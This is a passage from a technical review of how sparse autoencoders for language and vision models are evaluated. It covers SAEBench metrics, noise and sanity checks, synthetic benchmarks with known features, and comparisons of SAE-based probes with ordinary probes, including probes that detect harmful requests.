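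Zimmermann and colleagues saw something similar in an image model. Their measure was above chance for an untrained ResNet-50, whose neurons seemed to respond mostly to colour. It rose to about 0.93 after one pass through the training data, then declined as the network became a better classifier. They suspect that the network first learns simple patterns that people easily recognise and later replaces them with complex ones. If so, choosing the network with the highest score would favour simple features over useful ones.

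### When the metrics disagree

In a September 2026 study of vision SAEs, Chiaburu and colleagues compared an automated score with the metrics that researchers usually report. They cut each image into a 4 × 4 grid and had a captioning model describe every square. From these captions, a language model from Google's Gemma family wrote a description of each feature, then used it to predict the feature's activation on the squares of new images. It never saw the images. For example, Gemma described one feature as responding to "green vegetation", and its predictions correlated at 0.76 with the real activations. When the researchers shuffled the captions, the average score for one SAE fell from 0.35 to about zero.

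They checked the method against people in a survey with 16 valid participants and two features, one for branches and one for water. Participants described each feature from five images, then marked its activation as low, medium or high on ten more. Gemma did better than the average participant on both features. Gemma's and the participants' scores correlated at 0.62 across 14 images (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87), which suggests that the same images were difficult for both. The survey covered only two features, both easy to name, so it can't show whether the score separates clear features from muddled ones.

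Chiaburu and colleagues then trained three types of SAE on each combination of three vision models and three datasets, giving nine SAEs of each type. Vanilla SAEs use a sparsity penalty, TopK SAEs keep a fixed number of the strongest features, and MP-SAEs pick features one at a time. The table gives the range for each type.

| SAE type | Share of features active | Variance explained | Monosemanticity score | Automated score |
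|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | 50% | 93–99% | 0.003–0.106 | 0.15–0.35 |
| TopK | 20% | 90–99% | 0.002–0.058 | 0.02–0.16 |
| MP-SAE | 0.8% | 89–99% | 0.0004–0.015 | 0.28–0.43 |

All 27 SAEs reconstructed their activations well, whatever their automated score. The researchers also measured how similar the dictionary's directions are to one another, how far they lie from real activations, and how many pairs of features ever occur together. Only three pairs of metrics had correlations stronger than 0.6, and two of those had the opposite sign from what the researchers expected. The automated score and the monosemanticity score did not correlate strongly with each other or with any other metric.

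The monosemanticity score is supposed to measure whether the images that activate a feature resemble one another. Chiaburu and colleagues calculate it as

MS = (1 / n(n − 1)) × Σ aᵢaⱼSᵢⱼ

The sum runs over all pairs of different images. Here n is the number of images, aᵢ is the feature's activation on image i, scaled to between 0 and 1, and Sᵢⱼ is the similarity of images i and j, computed with another vision model.

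This formula is flawed because it divides by the number of all pairs, including those that don't activate the feature. Suppose a feature is fully active on 10 nearly identical photographs out of 1,000 and inactive on the rest. Only 90 of the 999,000 ordered pairs contribute to the sum, so the score is about 0.00009. A useless feature that is almost fully active on nearly every image scores about the average similarity of all images, perhaps 0.1, which is roughly a thousand times higher. Dividing by Σ aᵢaⱼ instead would give the selective feature a score close to 1.

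The results fit this arithmetic. For every combination of vision model and dataset, the vanilla SAE has the highest monosemanticity score and the MP-SAE the lowest, the same order as their shares of active features. The score is also higher for the vision model's original neurons than for SAE features (0.060 to 0.050 in one comparison), while the automated score is higher for the SAE (0.35 to 0.28). Some of the disagreement may come from this formula rather than from a deep difficulty in measuring interpretability.

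The result has other limits. The measure of how many pairs of features occur together was at its maximum for 23 of the 27 SAEs, so it could hardly correlate with anything. The TopK SAEs kept about 2,460 of their 12,288 features active at once, far more than Qwen-Scope's SAEs do. Still, the study gives good reason to test whether a dictionary's features make sense rather than rely on its reconstruction or geometry.

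### What a high score supports

Automated scores also depend on choices unrelated to the SAE. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) repeatedly scored about 250 features from each of two language models, changing one part of the procedure at a time. It measured the share of score variation that came from stable differences between features, where 1 means that every feature keeps its score and values near 0 mean that the differences are mostly noise.

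When they only drew new example texts from the same collection, this figure for the smaller model was about 0 for simulation, 0.18 for detection and 0.35 for fuzzing. For simulation and detection, the ten highest-scoring features on one draw overlapped with the ten highest on another about as much as expected by chance. Rewording the descriptions made little difference to these two scores but changed the fuzzing scores a lot. For simulation on the smaller model, the choice of example texts accounted for 59% of the variance in scores, and the type of SAE for less than 7%.

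Averages over many features are steadier, but a small difference between two SAEs in different papers still means very little. A comparison should use the same texts and the same judge for both SAEs, and repeat the test with several draws.

A high score on new texts is decent evidence that a description predicts where a feature is active on similar texts, if shuffled descriptions score much lower. The score can also help people decide which features to look at first, especially if it is averaged over many trials. But the results from random networks show that the feature needn't be something the model learned. The score also doesn't measure whether the feature affects the model's output.

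## What SAE benchmark suites measure

Researchers first judged SAEs by how accurately they reconstruct a model's activations at a given sparsity. The usual measure of sparsity is L0, the average number of features active on a token. If two SAEs have the same L0, the one with the lower reconstruction error counts as better. This comparison takes little compute, needs no labels and matches the training objective. Researchers also had no obvious alternative, since nobody has a list of a language model's true features to check an SAE's features against.

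Low error at a low L0 doesn't make an SAE useful. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) point out in *SAEBench* that an SAE with unlimited features could reconstruct every activation vector perfectly with an L0 of 1. It would only need a separate feature for each vector, and it would explain nothing. The "police van" direction in the toy dictionary is a small example, because it made the code sparser by hiding the wheel.

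SAEBench therefore adds other tests. Karvonen and colleagues ran its eight evaluations on more than 200 SAEs of seven types, with about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 features each. Their main comparisons use the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google.

### The eight scores

The suite uses **loss recovered** to measure how well the SAE reconstructs a layer's activations. The researchers run the model on web text three times: with the original activations, with the SAE's reconstruction in their place, and with zeros in their place. Each run gives a loss H, the model's error at predicting the next token.

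Loss recovered = (H(SAE) − H(zeros)) / (H(normal) − H(zeros))

If the model's loss is 2.5 normally, 2.7 with the SAE's reconstruction and 12 with the layer zeroed, the score is (12 − 2.7)/(12 − 2.5), or about 0.98. Zeroing a whole layer raises the loss so much that even a mediocre reconstruction can score close to 1.

**Automated interpretability** is the detection test from the previous section. GPT-4o-mini describes 1,000 features and then judges which of 14 texts activate each one. Four of the texts are chosen for their activations and ten are random. The score is the judge's accuracy. If a feature is inactive on all ten random texts, a judge that labels every text inactive scores 10/14, or 71%.

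**Sparse probing** starts from labelled texts, such as biographies tagged with the person's profession. For each of 35 yes-or-no questions, the researchers find the k features whose average activation differs most between "yes" texts and "no" texts. They train a probe on those features alone and report its accuracy on new texts. The main results use k = 1, so they measure whether a single feature tracks a concept chosen in advance.

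**Feature absorption** uses the first letters of words. The researchers train a probe on the model's activations to find the direction for "starts with S", and use sparse probing to identify the SAE's main features for that letter. For each word, they then measure how much the main features and the other features contribute along the probe's direction:

Absorption = others / (others + main)

If the main feature contributes 2 on the word "short" and a feature for that specific word contributes 6, absorption is 6/8 = 0.75. Absorption is zero for a word if the main features account for the whole signal. The published score is one minus the average absorption, so higher is better.

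**RAVEL** tests whether someone can edit one fact without disturbing others. For example, researchers take some feature values from the token "Tokyo" and insert them at "Paris". Ideally, the model then places Paris in Japan but still says people there speak French. To choose which features to transfer, SAEBench learns a binary mask over the dictionary, a method from Chaudhary and Geiger's 2024 evaluation of open SAEs on factual knowledge in GPT-2 Small. The score averages how often the target fact changes (cause) and how often the other facts stay the same (isolation). An edit that does nothing scores 0 on cause and 1 on isolation, so its overall score is 0.5.

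**Spurious correlation removal (SCR)** tests whether an SAE keeps two concepts apart, such as gender and profession:

1. Train a probe to tell professors from nurses, using only male professors and female nurses. The probe can use gender as a clue.
2. Train a second probe to detect gender, and find the features that contribute most to its answers.
3. Set the top features (20 in the main results) to zero and test the first probe on a balanced set of men and women in both professions.

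SCR = (A(after) − A(before)) / (A(ideal) − A(before))

Here A is accuracy on the balanced set, and "ideal" refers to a probe trained directly on the intended concept. Suppose the biased probe has 70% accuracy, the ideal probe has 95%, and zeroing the gender features raises the biased probe's accuracy to 80%. The score is 10/25 = 0.4, meaning that zeroing the features closes 40% of the gap between the two probes. If those features also carried information about professions, zeroing them could lower accuracy and make the score negative.

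**Targeted probe perturbation (TPP)** extends this idea to several classes. The researchers train a probe for each profession, zero the features that matter most to one of them, and compare the damage. If the attorney probe loses 20 points of accuracy and the others lose 2 on average, the score is 0.18. (The paper's formula subtracts in the opposite order, which would make good scores negative, but the published scores are positive.)

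**Unlearning** tests whether suppressing certain features lowers a model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology. The test selects features that are active on biology texts but rarely on Wikipedia, and sets them to a negative value whenever they activate. It tries 16 settings, keeps those that preserve at least 99% accuracy on unrelated questions, and reports the lowest accuracy on the biology questions. Picking the best setting afterward makes the result look somewhat better than choosing one in advance would.

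### Better reconstruction, worse separation

The most striking results came from Matryoshka SAEs. A Matryoshka SAE is trained to reconstruct the activations first from a small block at the start of its dictionary, then from larger blocks that contain it. The small block has little room for specialised features such as "police van", so general features such as "wheel" have to reconstruct the activations without relying on them.

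Matryoshka SAEs ranked fifth of the seven types on loss recovered, a measure of reconstruction, when L0 was below 100. But they did best on absorption, sparse probing, RAVEL, SCR and TPP at L0 values between 40 and 200. Karvonen and colleagues report a lead of 30 to 40% on SCR and absorption. Someone who chose an SAE by reconstruction would have missed the type that separated concepts best.

ReLU SAEs, the original type, were worst at reconstruction but had the best single-feature probing scores when L0 was above 200. Larger dictionaries improved loss recovered and automated interpretability but made absorption and SCR worse for most types, though Matryoshka SAEs largely avoided this decline. The decline is probably because general features split into narrower ones as the dictionary grows, so 20 features cover less of a concept.

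These results may not carry over to other models. The Matryoshka advantage on SCR disappeared on Pythia-160M, a much smaller language model. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that small models represent professions and similar concepts too weakly for the test to work. Similarly, *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Dictionary Size for Unlearning and Mechanistic Interpretability in LLMs* (Hatua, Cano and Subudhi, 2026) found that larger dictionaries made unlearning more selective in larger models but not in GPT-2 Small.

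### Mostly a contest among SAEs

SAEBench mainly ranks SAEs against one another, but it includes some other methods for comparison. Every chart shows PCA. On sparse probing, all the SAEs beat individual positions in the activation vector, which score about 0.65. SAE features also get higher automated interpretability scores than neurons. But these baselines are weak. On RAVEL, Karvonen and colleagues trained a supervised method that scored 0.87, while two widely used SAEs for the same model scored about 0.70. They acknowledge that other methods beat SAEs on several tasks, and say they kept those tasks to cover a wide range of abilities.

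SCR is scaled so that the ideal probe, which anyone with balanced data can train without an SAE, scores 1. An SCR of 0.4 may still be impressive if no balanced data exist, but SAEBench doesn't compare it with other ways of removing gender from a probe. A high rank in the suite is therefore a reason to prefer one SAE to another, but it doesn't yet justify using an SAE instead of a different method.

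The suite can at least partly distinguish a trained language model from an untrained one, which Heap and colleagues had found fuzzing scores often couldn't do. Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia-1B and on a version with random parameters. The trained model's SAEs did clearly better on sparse probing and SCR, only slightly better on automated interpretability, and worse on TPP. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because probes do worse on the random model to begin with, which leaves less accuracy for TPP's interventions to remove.

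### How noisy are the scores?

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) measured the noise in six of the suite's scores by computing each one five times on the same SAE, changing only the random seed. The SAE, published by Google for Gemma-2-2B, has about 65,000 features. When two SAEs are tested once each, their scores have to differ by about 3.93 × s for the difference to be statistically significant, where s is the standard deviation across runs. The table applies this rule at SAEBench's main settings.

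| Score | Average | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, 1 feature | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| SCR, 20 features | 0.263 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 20 features | 0.045 | 0.063 |

For TPP, the smallest difference that can be reliably detected is larger than the score itself, so researchers can learn almost nothing from a single run. SCR is precise enough to detect a 30% lead, or about 0.08 here.

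Even a metric with low noise can fail to separate SAEs that are nearly alike, and people trying to improve a design are usually comparing SAEs like that. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE three times each. On several metrics, including single-feature sparse probing, a different variant scored best in each of the three runs. Only seven of 34 metrics could reliably separate the variants, and four of those measured reconstruction. Researchers may have kept using reconstruction error partly because it ranks SAEs clearly, even if that isn't the ranking they need.

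Chanin also followed four quite different SAEs through training. With 500 features set to zero, both SCR and TPP fell as training went on, which would mean training makes an SAE worse. SCR also fell for two of the four SAEs when only ten features were zeroed. The most reliable alternative was sae-probes, a newer version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of five.

### Random SAEs

Another check is to damage an SAE on purpose and see which scores change. Chanin took a published SAE with about 16,000 features and either shuffled the directions in its decoder, so that each feature added the wrong direction back, or replaced all its weights with random numbers while keeping L0 the same.

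| Score | Original | Shuffled decoder | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 5 features | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| sae-probes, 5 features | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| RAVEL | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| SCR, 10 features | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| TPP, 10 features | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

Shuffling left the first three scores unchanged because they depend only on when features are active, which the decoder does not affect. An SAE can therefore do well on them even if its directions are useless for changing the model. Random weights lowered all six scores, but sparse probing still reached 74%. With thousands of random features to choose from, some will correlate with almost any concept. The random SAE's interpretability score of 0.694 is close to what a judge could get by always answering "no".

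Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used a harder comparison, in which they froze one part of the SAE at random values and trained the rest. In one baseline they froze the decoder's directions. In a second, they let each direction move a limited distance from its random start, keeping a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 (where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). In a third, they froze the encoder's weights, which largely determine when each feature is active. These are the results for one type of SAE on the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B:

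| SAE | Variance explained | Sparse probing, 1 feature | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Frozen directions | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Nearly frozen directions | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The nearly frozen SAE also scored 0.88 on automated interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained one. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match trained SAEs, so the usual scores aren't enough to show that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

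"Match" is too strong, because the baseline closest to the trained SAE on probing is well behind it on RAVEL, and the one that equals it on RAVEL is 6 points behind on probing. Across all the models and layers tested, trained SAEs scored significantly higher in all 30 comparisons on variance explained, 21 of 30 on sparse probing and 20 of 30 on RAVEL. Some of the ties mean little. On a later layer of Gemma-2-2B, for example, the trained SAEs scored 0.51 on RAVEL and the baselines 0.49 to 0.51, which is about what an edit that does nothing would score.

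The baselines are also less random than they sound. Sparse probing doesn't use the decoder, so an SAE with frozen directions and a trained encoder can still learn when to activate its features. The fairer control for that score is the frozen encoder, which reached 0.638, about the same as a single position in the activation vector. The trained SAE scored 8 points higher. The nearly frozen directions can still move quite a lot, since they only have to keep a cosine similarity of 0.8 with their starting directions. A direction that starts perpendicular to some true feature can move until its similarity to that feature is 0.6.

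The RAVEL result is harder to explain away. When Korznikov and colleagues tightened the limit to 0.95, which allows a similarity of only about 0.3 to such a feature, the score was still 0.681. A mask trained on thousands of examples seems able to edit facts fairly well using mostly random directions. A good RAVEL score is therefore weak evidence that the SAE found the directions the model uses.

### Similar scores from different features

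If many dictionaries can get similar scores, two SAEs with the same score may contain different features. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this by comparing SAEs trained on activations from 5, 25 or 50 million tokens with SAEs trained on 500 million. They used four types of SAE and three language models.

Many scores hardly changed when SAEs were trained on less data. For one ReLU SAE on Gemma-2-2B, cutting the training data from 500 million tokens to 5 million lowered loss recovered from 0.995 to 0.993 and raised RAVEL from 0.641 to 0.657. Sparse probing fell from 0.805 to 0.756, more than a change of seed would normally explain. This SAE was atypical, with about 1,300 features active on each token compared with the usual 20 to 200, but the pattern was similar for sparser types. On several scores, the SAEs trained on less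 data sometimes did better.

To compare the features themselves, Ghosh and colleagues matched each feature of the smaller-data SAE with one in the reference SAE, once by encoder weights and once by decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if both methods gave the same match and both cosine similarities were above 0.7.

| Training tokens | Shared features, BatchTopK | Shared features, ReLU |
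|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 28.9% | 47.3% |

BatchTopK SAEs limit the average number of active features across a batch of tokens. With a tenth of the data, most features still had no close match in the reference SAE.

Less data is only one possible cause. Paulo and Belrose had earlier found that two SAEs trained on the same data from different random starts share only about 30% of their features, so 28.9% isn't low by comparison. However, the SAEs here probably started from the same random values, which should have increased their overlap. In two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues give as examples, the feature has the same number in both dictionaries, which would otherwise be a remarkable coincidence. In one of these pairs, the feature from the SAE trained on less data responds to the word "average" and its partner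 responds to mathematical formatting, so even the looser kind of match can pair unrelated features.

None of SAEBench's eight scores tests whether a feature reappears when the SAE is retrained. A claim that a model "has a feature for deception" requires this, though any dictionary that works is enough for someone who only wants a good detector or a clean edit.

### Benchmarks with known features

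Researchers can check a dictionary against the true features only by building activations from features they already know. They have long done this on a small scale, and several papers from 2025 used artificial models to study correlated or hierarchical features. Some of these models had fewer than ten features, and nobody could compare results across the papers because each one built its own model.

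Korznikov and colleagues tested four types of SAE on data built from 3,200 features, each a random direction in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time. When all features were equally common, three of the four types explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK found 3 of the 3,200. TopK found 99.9%, so the task was solvable. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, all four types explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7 to 9%, nearly all of them common ones.

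*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) provides a larger standard test with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Some features tend to occur together, and others form hierarchies, so that a "golden retriever" feature can be active only if "dog" is. The SAEs have only 4,096 features, because real SAEs probably also have fewer features than the model does. One score is the average cosine similarity between the SAE's directions and the true directions they are paired with. Another is F1, calculated by treating each SAE feature as a detector of its closest true feature. F1 is high only if the detector rarely misses the feature and rarely gives false alarms.

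Matryoshka SAEs recovered the features best despite poor reconstruction, as in SAEBench. Matching pursuit SAEs (MP-SAEs) showed the opposite pattern. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso represented the features in fewer dimensions, these SAEs explained more of the variance but recovered the features less well, apparently because they exploited the overlap between directions. This is the clearest evidence against judging SAEs by reconstruction, because the true features are known here and the two measures move in opposite directions.

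The ranking of SAE types is less certain. Korznikov and colleagues also ran their four types on SynthSAEBench, and Matryoshka came last. They used different training settings and a different measure of recovery, and either difference could explain the disagreement.

No SAE did very well. The best F1 was about 0.88, while probes trained with labels averaged 0.974. The labels gave the probes an advantage, but the test also favored SAEs because the artificial activations are sums of directions, as SAEs assume. A real model's activations may not be.

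Known features also make it possible to test the benchmark scores. Chanin built artificial versions of three SAEBench tests and ran them on 35 SAEs. The rank correlation between sparse probing scores and true recovery was mostly 0.5 to 0.9 for concepts that the dictionary could at least partly cover. But with 16 features per probe, almost every SAE scored above 0.99 on simple concepts, although their true recovery ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

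With ten features zeroed, TPP scores did not correlate with recovery. SCR scores did, at 0.65, but a perfect SAE, built from the true features, scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained ones. SCR's correlation with recovery was −0.31 with 50 features zeroed and −0.64 with 500, so better SAEs tended to get worse scores. SAEBench's main results use 20 zeroed features, which is between ten, where SCR roughly works, and 50, where its correlation is negative.

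Chanin recommends dropping both scores, which would remove two of the five tests on which Matryoshka SAEs came first in SAEBench. Their wins on sparse probing and RAVEL are more reliable, and their win on absorption, which the audit didn't cover, may be too.

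## Do SAE features make better probes?

SAEBench's sparse probing score leaves open whether a probe on SAE features does better than an ordinary probe on the model's activations.

There is reason to expect SAE features to make better probes. An ordinary probe learns one weight for each of the several thousand numbers in a layer's activations. With only 20 training examples, many sets of weights separate the classes perfectly, and most of them rely on patterns that appear in the sample by chance. A probe limited to a few SAE features has fewer ways to fit such patterns. If the features are meaningful, the ones it uses are also more likely to relate to the property it is meant to detect.

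Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested this argument in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025). They expected SAE probes to have an advantage when training examples are few, unbalanced or mislabelled, or when the test data differ from the training data. They didn't expect an advantage with plenty of clean data, because an SAE loses some of the information in the activations.

### Building the two probes

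For an ordinary linear probe, researchers take the activation vector x on the last token of each text and fit a logistic regression:

p = σ(w·x + b)

Here σ turns the sum into p, the estimated probability that the answer is "yes". Training fits the weights w and offset b to the labelled examples, with a penalty on large weights.

Each SAE probe is a logistic regression on the k features whose average activations differ most between "yes" and "no" examples, the selection method used in SAEBench's sparse probing. The regression includes a penalty that pushes unneeded weights to zero.

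Suppose the task is to detect spam. A feature for prizes averages 3.0 on spam and 0.2 on other emails, a difference of 2.8. A feature for greetings averages 5.0 on spam and 4.6 on other emails, a difference of 0.4. With k = 1, the probe uses only the prize feature because its difference is larger.

This ranking ignores the scale of each feature. A third feature that averages 60 on spam and 56 on other emails would rank above the prize feature, even if its values vary so much that it hardly separates the two. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) acknowledge this weakness in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, but note that correcting for scale helps only when k is below about 32.

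### 113 datasets and four kinds of difficulty

Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question about a text, such as whether a headline ran on the front page, whether one sentence follows from another, or whether an athlete plays basketball. Most of the experiments used one layer of Gemma-2-9B and SAEs that Google had published for it. Probes were scored by AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a random "yes" example above a random "no" example. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

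With so many SAEs to choose from, some SAE probe will beat the baseline on almost any test set by luck. The researchers therefore imitated someone who has to choose a method before seeing the test data:

1. Train five kinds of baseline on the raw activations: logistic regression, regression on PCA directions, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and small neural networks.
2. Choose the one with the best AUC on validation data and record its AUC on test data.
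3. Add SAE probes to the set and choose again.
4. Subtract the first test AUC from the second.

Adding an SAE probe to the available options can lower the test score. Suppose the best baseline scores 0.91 on validation data and 0.90 on test data, while an SAE probe scores 0.92 and 0.88. Someone who chooses by validation score will pick the SAE probe and score 0.02 lower on the test data than with the baseline.

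The SAE probes used dictionaries of about 16,000, 131,000 and 1 million features, with k set to 16 or 128. Validation scores predict test scores poorly when data is mislabelled or shifted, so the researchers compared a single SAE probe directly with logistic regression in those settings.

| Condition | What varied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Up to 1,024 training examples | SAE probe chosen on 14 of 113 datasets, slight fall in average AUC |
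| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No average gain at any size |
| Unbalanced classes | 5% to 95% "yes" examples | No average gain at any ratio |
| Wrong labels | 0% to 50% of labels flipped | No average gain at any noise level |
| Shifted test data | 8 datasets, with translated or otherwise altered texts | SAE probe often worse |

SAE probes did win on individual datasets, but validation scores didn't identify those datasets reliably enough for anyone to benefit.

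The selection procedure has two problems. Adding several SAE probes creates more chances to pick one that happens to do well on the validation data. And with very few training examples, many methods had perfect validation scores, and the researchers broke ties in favour of the SAE. Neither problem explains the negative result, because logistic regression also had the higher average AUC in every condition when they compared the methods directly. They had also picked the SAEs partly by their test scores on the ordinary datasets, which should have helped the SAE probes a little. The results on Llama-3.1-8B were similar, apart from a few datasets on which SAE probes did unusually well, but the researchers didn't repeat the test with shifted data on that model.

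One SAE feature failed when the data shifted from English to French. It detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC fell to 0.64 when the texts were translated into French. The feature was less active on the phrase in all 15 other languages tested than in English, and completely inactive in French. It was easy to recognise and had an accurate description, "mentions of living rooms or parlors", but it represented the English phrase rather than the concept of a living room.

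### Results that first looked like wins

An earlier Anthropic study reported a slight advantage for SAE probes. It used max-pooling, which takes each feature's highest value across all tokens in the text, while Kantamneni and colleagues initially used only the last token. When they switched to max-pooling, the share of datasets on which SAE probes beat the last-token baselines rose from 2.2% to 19.6%.

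However, the SAE probe was now using the whole text and the baseline a single token. Max-pooling the raw activations works poorly, since there is little reason to expect the highest value of a single neuron to mean anything. The researchers therefore trained an attention probe, which learns which tokens to look at as well as what to look for:

score = Σₜ aₜ(v·xₜ), with aₜ = exp(q·xₜ) / Σₛ exp(q·xₛ)

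Here xₜ is the activation vector on token t. The learned vector v measures the evidence on each token, and q determines how much that token counts. When the baselines included this probe, the SAE's share of wins fell to 8.7%. The exact shares aren't reliable, because the three percentages correspond to 1, 9 and 4 datasets out of 46, but the paper gives a sample of 60. Still, about half of the apparent wins depended on a weak baseline.

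The researchers also used SAE features to look for flaws in the datasets. One dataset asks whether a person or ChatGPT wrote a text. A single feature had an AUC of 0.82 on it, but that feature was active mainly on full stops and other punctuation. ChatGPT's texts more often ended with a full stop and people's texts with a space, so a probe could do well by detecting only how a text ended. An ordinary probe revealed the same flaw. When the researchers ran it on 2.8 million tokens of general text, its highest scores were mostly on punctuation.

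They found wrong labels in CoLA, a collection of sentences marked as grammatical or ungrammatical. One feature was active on ungrammatical text, including sentences labeled grammatical in CoLA, such as "He will can go". Logistic regression also revealed similar errors, even though it was trained on the faulty labels. To estimate how many labels were wrong, they had three language models vote on 1,000 sentences, and the majority vote differed from CoLA's label on 25% of them.

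On the disputed sentences, the single feature agreed with the vote considerably more often than logistic regression did. But the two were about equally accurate across all sentences, so the feature must have done worse on the correctly labeled ones. It was better at finding label errors than at judging grammar. The vote is also an imperfect standard, since native speakers in an earlier check disagreed with only 13% of the labels.

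In both cases, the researchers found the flaw with the SAE first and with the baseline only afterwards. SAEs have two advantages for discovering such flaws, though not for classification. Their features often come with descriptions, which saves work. An SAE probe also lists each feature separately, whereas a linear probe combines all its clues into one direction, which may hide a flaw that is only the third most important clue.

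### Google DeepMind's test on harmful requests

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar comparison on a practical problem, detecting whether a user is asking a chat model for something harmful. They trained probes on about 4,000 requests, then tested them on a set of similar requests and a set of 3,850 requests from different sources. The second set included disguised harmful requests and harmless ones that looked harmful, in forms that didn't appear in training. If SAE features track the concepts that matter, a probe on a few of them should generalize better to the second set than a dense probe, which uses the whole activation vector.

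Instead, the dense probe generalized better, with nearly perfect results on both test sets. A probe on a single SAE feature couldn't fit the training data. With around 20 features, SAE probes were almost perfect on requests similar to the training data but distinctly worse on new kinds of request.

The researchers suspected that they had trained their SAEs on too little chat data. Training the SAEs further on conversations closed only about half the gap to the dense probe, and training new SAEs entirely on chat did no better. Linear probes trained on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations did worse than probes trained on the original activations, so the SAE had discarded some relevant information.

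That doesn't fully explain why the chosen features generalised badly. The model may have no single concept of harmful intent, and the dense probe combines many weaker signals, or the model may have the concept but the SAE failed to learn it. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

The comparison was also a little unfair to SAEs. While inspecting the SAE's features, the researchers noticed that one of the best at separating the classes responded to question marks. In their early data, only the harmless examples contained questions. They removed this and other formatting differences before the final comparison, which presumably helped the dense probe too. They think they might have found the problem without an SAE, given more time.

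After this study, the team gave fundamental SAE research lower priority, partly because of the probing results. Other groups had also found SAEs weak at unlearning and steering, and simple supervised methods had beaten them at detecting concepts on the AxBench benchmark. Known defects such as feature absorption were another reason. Smith and colleagues argued that if SAEs were a big step forward, it shouldn't be so hard to find tasks on which they beat the baselines. They expected SAEs to remain useful for exploring unexplained behaviour, and said they might return to the research if someone made progress on the main defects.

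In December 2025 the team released another collection of SAEs and related tools, Gemma Scope 2, for Google's Gemma 3 models. For monitoring, however, its published work has relied on ordinary probes. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) compares how well linear probes, small neural networks, attention probes and prompted language models detect requests for help with cyberattacks, but it doesn't include SAE probes.

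Their best probes were about as accurate as a prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost, and the work informed Google's deployment of probes in Gemini. The main difficulty was that probes trained on short texts did badly on long ones. The researchers dealt with this by changing how a probe combines evidence across tokens. One design uses the highest score on any token instead of a weighted average, so the rest of a long text doesn't dilute the score of a short harmful passage.

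### Where SAE probes did better

Tillman and Mossing (2025) at OpenAI got better results with a GPT-4o SAE with about 500,000 features in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*. They tested probes for harassment, violence, false answers to factual questions and the sentiment of film reviews. SAE probes using max-pooling and about 1,000 features generally beat probes on the last token's raw activations. The exception was sentiment with few training examples, where the last token seems to carry most of the information and the other tokens add noise.

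The advantage was less reliable when the test data differed from the training data. The researchers tested two tasks under two such shifts, from English to other languages and between conversations and single passages. In two of the four cases, SAE probes generalised worse than last-token probes with the same accuracy on familiar data. The study also did not include an attention probe, the baseline that removed about half of the SAE's wins in Kantamneni and colleagues' experiment.

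A different method, prompted probing, did better overall. Researchers add a question after the text, such as "Does this text contain violence?", and train an ordinary probe on the last token of the combined prompt. The model gathers the relevant information at that token as it processes the question. Prompted probes needed fewer examples than SAE probes and generalised at least as well as ordinary last-token probes in all four cases. But the model has to process the text again with the question, whereas the other probes reuse activations it has already computed.

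The strongest case for SAE probes comes from a commercial system. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) describes a detector that finds names, addresses, phone numbers and emails in messages to AI agents run by Rakuten, a Japanese technology company. For privacy reasons, the developers could train only on artificial messages, but the detector had to work on real ones in English and Japanese. They trained probes on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, which ran alongside the main model.

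SAE probes missed fewer pieces of personal information in the real messages than ordinary probes or attention probes did, and Rakuten deployed the SAE probes. The comparison involved a real distribution shift and a practical purpose, and it included the attention probe baseline that the OpenAI study lacked. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it had an interest in the result, but it also reports that a smaller language model fine-tuned for the task matched the SAE probes at finding the exact boundaries of each item and beat them when finding half of the item was enough.

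Goodfire suggests several reasons why its result differs from earlier ones. The shift may have been larger, and its SAE had only about 33,000 features, which might split concepts less finely. The probes classified individual tokens instead of whole texts, and much of the data was in Japanese, which Llama 3.1 8B doesn't officially support. On data like the training set, SAE probes beat ordinary probes in Japanese and in the mixed-language setting but not in English alone, which somewhat supports the language explanation. But the Japanese test also used a different version of Llama and a different SAE, and nobody has yet isolated the cause.

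### Would better SAEs change the result?

One reply to the negative results is that current SAEs are immature, in which case newer designs should make better probes. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight SAE types published between October 2023 and December 2024. Newer types tended to make slightly better probes, but the trend wasn't statistically significant.

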